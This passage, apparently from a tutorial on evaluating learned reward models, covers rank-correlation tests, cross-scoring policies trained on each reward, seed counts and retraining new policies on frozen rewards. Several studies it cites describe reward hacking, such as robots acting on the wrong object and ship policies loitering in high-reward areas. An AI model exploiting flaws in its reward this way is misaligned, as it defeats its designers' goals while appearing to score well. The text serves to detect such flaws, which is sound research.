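$P$ counts the pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and $Q$ counts those they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts those tied only in the person's judgements. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. With 7 matching pairs, 2 reversed pairs and 1 pair tied only under the reward function, it is $5/\sqrt{10 \times 9} = 0.53$.

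This coefficient can't separate good reward functions from mediocre ones if every pair sets an expert against a much weaker agent. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, fill in the steps between the two:

1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate $Q_E(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards.
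2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve it in small steps, with $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_E(s,a)/\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ gives smaller steps. Wang and colleagues prove that every exact step improves the policy.
4. Run each policy in the series from the same starting states and compute its return under the reward model being tested.
5. Compute the rank correlation between those returns and the order in which the policies were made.

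The researchers tried the method on DoorKey, a gridworld where an agent fetches a key and opens a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They built five reward functions whose order of quality they knew.

| Reward function | Trajectory coefficient, both tasks | New method, DoorKey | New method, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped true reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
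| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

An estimated STARC distance did worse in HalfCheetah, even though the estimate used the true reward. It placed the shaped copy 0.67 from the true reward and the version with a small bonus only 0.25 away. The cause may be sampling error, which Skalse and colleagues also encountered in Reacher.

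The same series of policies can be used to test any number of reward models, so two reward models can be compared by how each ranks the policies. But the series contains only behaviour between the rejected trajectories and the expert's. A reward model that overrates spinning an arm fast could get a perfect score if no policy in the series does this. Wang and colleagues say that a high score is evidence for a reward model only on behaviour that the trajectories cover. They also warn that too little data makes the estimate of $Q_E$, and therefore the order of the series, unreliable.

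### Training policies and cross-scoring them

If tests that need less compute still suggest a difference in behaviour, the next step is to freeze both reward models and train several new policies on each. The starting policy, algorithm, number of steps and KL penalty should be the same for both, and the two models' scores should have the same spread. Every finished policy should then be scored with both reward models and, where possible, with a more trusted measure, such as human ratings or a count of completed tasks.

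Suppose we train one group of robot vacuum cleaners with reward model A and another with reward model B. The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Each reward model's scores are scaled so that the untrained robot gets 0 and the better of the two trained groups gets 100.

| | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| Robots trained on A | 100 | 70 |
| Robots trained on B | 40 | 100 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because each reward model has its own scale. Each group does best under its own reward model, so training worked well enough to expose a real disagreement between the two models. The table doesn't show which reward model is wrong, so the next table adds the share of dust collected, which is the trusted measure, and how often robots from the two groups choose the same route.

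| Case | Under A: A's robots / B's robots | Under B: A's robots / B's robots | Dust: A's robots / B's robots | Same route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 100 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 80% / 80% | 96% |
| Different but equally good | 100 / 98 | 99 / 100 | 80% / 81% | 35% |
| Flaw in B | 100 / 40 | 70 / 100 | 80% / 20% | 10% |
| Failed optimisation on B | 100 / 55 | 100 / 60 | 80% / 45% | 30% |

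Two policies can behave differently and still earn the same return, so the test needs a direct measure of what they do. For language models, this could be the length of answers, the rate of refusals or the KL divergence between the policies.

Training on B is supposed to maximise B's score, so if robots trained on A score 100 under B and robots trained on B score only 60, optimisation has failed. A higher score for the robots trained on B would not prove that training succeeded, because both groups may have missed a still better policy.

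The trusted measure matters even when A and B agree, because it can reveal a flaw they share. They would share one if, for example, both groups of robots scored 100 under both reward models but collected little dust.

Tien and colleagues' Feeding task gives a real table of this kind, with the true reward in place of one of the learned models.

| | Scored by learned reward | Scored by true reward |
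|---|---|---|
| Policies trained on learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 |
| Policies trained on true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 |

The policies trained on the learned reward earned more than twice as much of it as the others, so their poor true return came from a flaw in the learned reward, not from a failure to optimise it.

An average return can also hide a change in the kinds of mistake a policy makes. *CriticHack* (2026) studied reward models that score robots from camera images and a description of the task. During training, the robots completed the task more often, but also more often did the right thing to the wrong object, such as opening another drawer. The reward models still separated successes from failures overall, because most failures were of other kinds and received low scores. As a result, neither of the usual checks, success rate and reward model accuracy, revealed the problem. Redrawing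 each video with the non-target objects back in their starting positions before scoring it stopped training from increasing these failures.

### How many seeds a claim needs

Two policies trained on the same reward model with different seeds also behave differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends measuring this variation by repeating a training recipe before comparing it with another. In the paper's experiments, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation, which is the only kind that most error bars include.

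If results are roughly bell-shaped with standard deviation $s$ between seeds, and each reward model is used to train $n$ policies, the 95% interval for the difference in averages extends about $t\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ on either side of the measured difference. The multiplier $t$ comes from a standard table and is larger for small samples.

| Policies per reward model | Smallest difference that can be claimed |
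|---|---|
| 3 | $2.3\,s$ |
| 5 | $1.5\,s$ |
| 10 | $0.9\,s$ |
| 20 | $0.6\,s$ |

With five robots per group and a standard deviation of 3 points, an observed difference of less than about 4 points would be too small to support a claim that the reward models produce different behaviour. To claim that they produce the same behaviour, one should state in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin, since the absence of a significant difference is not enough.

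*Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on two reward objectives, with three seeds each, and measured a behavioural score called the dependence gap. The gap was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for the first objective and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the second. The scores vary so much between seeds that comparing one run of each could have put either objective ahead. The averages differ by 0.056, but with this much variation, three seeds per objective are only enough to detect a difference of about 0.15 or more.

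In *MLToolBench* (2026), by contrast, three runs per method were enough to distinguish two ways of training an agent for machine-learning work. The weaker method succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of familiar tasks, and the stronger one averaged 20.8 percentage points higher. Every run of the stronger method beat every run of the weaker one. With three runs each, that would happen by chance one time in ten, so the size of the gap relative to the spread between runs is the stronger evidence. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the spread doesn't include variation from earlier training.

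Averages are a poor summary when some runs succeed and others fail badly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, raised their number of seeds from three to nine, dropped the two best and two worst results, and averaged the middle five. This gives a steadier comparison of typical results, but it would hide bad failures that occurred in only two of the nine runs, which a plot of every run would show.

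Which random seeds to vary depends on the claim. Comparing two particular reward models only requires varying the seed for policy training. Comparing two recipes for making reward models also requires training several reward models with each recipe. Suppose that returns vary with a standard deviation of 4 between reward models from one recipe and 4 between policies trained on the same reward model. Training ten policies on one reward model estimates the recipe's average return with a standard error of 4.2. Training two policies on each of five reward models takes the same number of policy runs and lowers the standard error to 2.2.

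### Old policies and new ones

Some methods train a policy and a reward model together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* calls that policy the sampler, because it supplies the behaviour that people compare, and calls a new policy trained on the frozen reward a relearner. Relearners can fail even when the sampler does well. In PointMaze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, for example, new policies failed on the two adversarial rewards whose original policies had done well, so testing only the original policies would have missed the problem with both reward models.

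*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* looked for causes in HalfCheetah. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each. The relearners performed worse when the sampler had trained for longer, even though the sampler itself performed better. A well-trained sampler supplied almost only good behaviour, and the researchers suspect that the reward model therefore learned too little about the clumsy behaviour every new policy starts with.

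They found another cause in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The samplers rarely visited the outer room, and some reward models gave spuriously high scores there. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' results hardly changed. Averaging lowers a spurious peak that only one of the models has. The tasks are simple, and the researchers warn that these remedies may not work at larger scale.

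New policies can also do better than the original. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 voyages of cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. For one type of reward model, the policy trained alongside it reached its destination in 4% of test voyages, compared with 9% for random movement. New policies trained on the frozen reward reached it in 59%, so judging the reward by its original policy would have wrongly suggested that the reward didn't work.

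Their other results show how much the choice of test matters. Routes computed directly from a simple linear reward were the most realistic. But the success rate of new policies trained on that reward peaked at 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% as the policies learned to loiter in high-reward areas. New policies trained on the reward model that best predicted the ships' next moves had a success rate of 35%, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three seeds.

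The length of training also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used preferences simulated from the true reward to correct flawed hand-written rewards, then trained new policies on the corrected ones. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control. With much longer training, the pandemic policies improved further, while the glucose policies got worse. The researchers advise training new policies for as many steps as they used when correcting the reward. When comparing two reward models, it is better to measure behaviour at several points in training, because a difference may appear late or change direction.

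If a new policy does badly and an older one did well, scoring both with the frozen reward shows whether the training or the reward is at fault. If the older policy scores higher, the new training failed to optimise the reward. If the new policy scores higher, the reward itself favours the bad behaviour.

### Changing the environment

All these results are specific to the test environment. Running the finished policies in a changed environment shows how robust they are, but a policy may fail there because it has memorised a route. Training new policies on the frozen rewards in the changed environment tests the reward models themselves. Gleave and colleagues did this after moving the wall in their maze so that the original policies would run into it.

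Researchers can use the earlier steps to choose which changes to make. If the saliency map highlights the score display, they can remove the display. If two reward models differ mainly on plums and durians, researchers can take the apricots out of the shop. For a chatbot, one might use prompts in another language, longer conversations or a different starting model. A few changes aimed at a suspected flaw are likely to reveal more than many random ones, although they can miss flaws nobody suspected.

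### What to report

The following table lists what a reader needs to judge a claim, with invented entries for a team that has replaced its reward model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Distributions and direction | $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{new}}\,\|\,P_{\text{old}})$ between softmax distributions over the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts |
| States | 2,000 prompts, each with 8 responses from the starting policy and 4 from policies trained on each reward model |
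| Normalisation | Mean removed for each prompt; one standard deviation for each reward model |
| Temperature | 1 standard deviation, with results at 0.5 and 2 in an appendix |
| Divergence and seed baseline | 0.30 nats (95% interval 0.27 to 0.33), against 0.02 to 0.05 between seeds of the old recipe |
| Optimisation method | PPO from the same starting policy, with the same KL penalty and number of steps, on scores with equal spread |
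| Cross-scores | Each group of policies scores highest under its own reward model |
| Behavioural evidence | Refusals rose from 12% to 19%, with five policies per reward model and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds |
| Changed conditions | In other languages, 14% and 15%, with the same spread |

With five policies per reward model and a standard deviation of 2 points, the team can only claim differences of about 3 points or more. It can therefore say that training on the new reward model instead of the old one raises refusals on prompts like these by about 7 points. It cannot claim an increase in other languages, and without human ratings of the refusals, it cannot say whether the change is an improvement.
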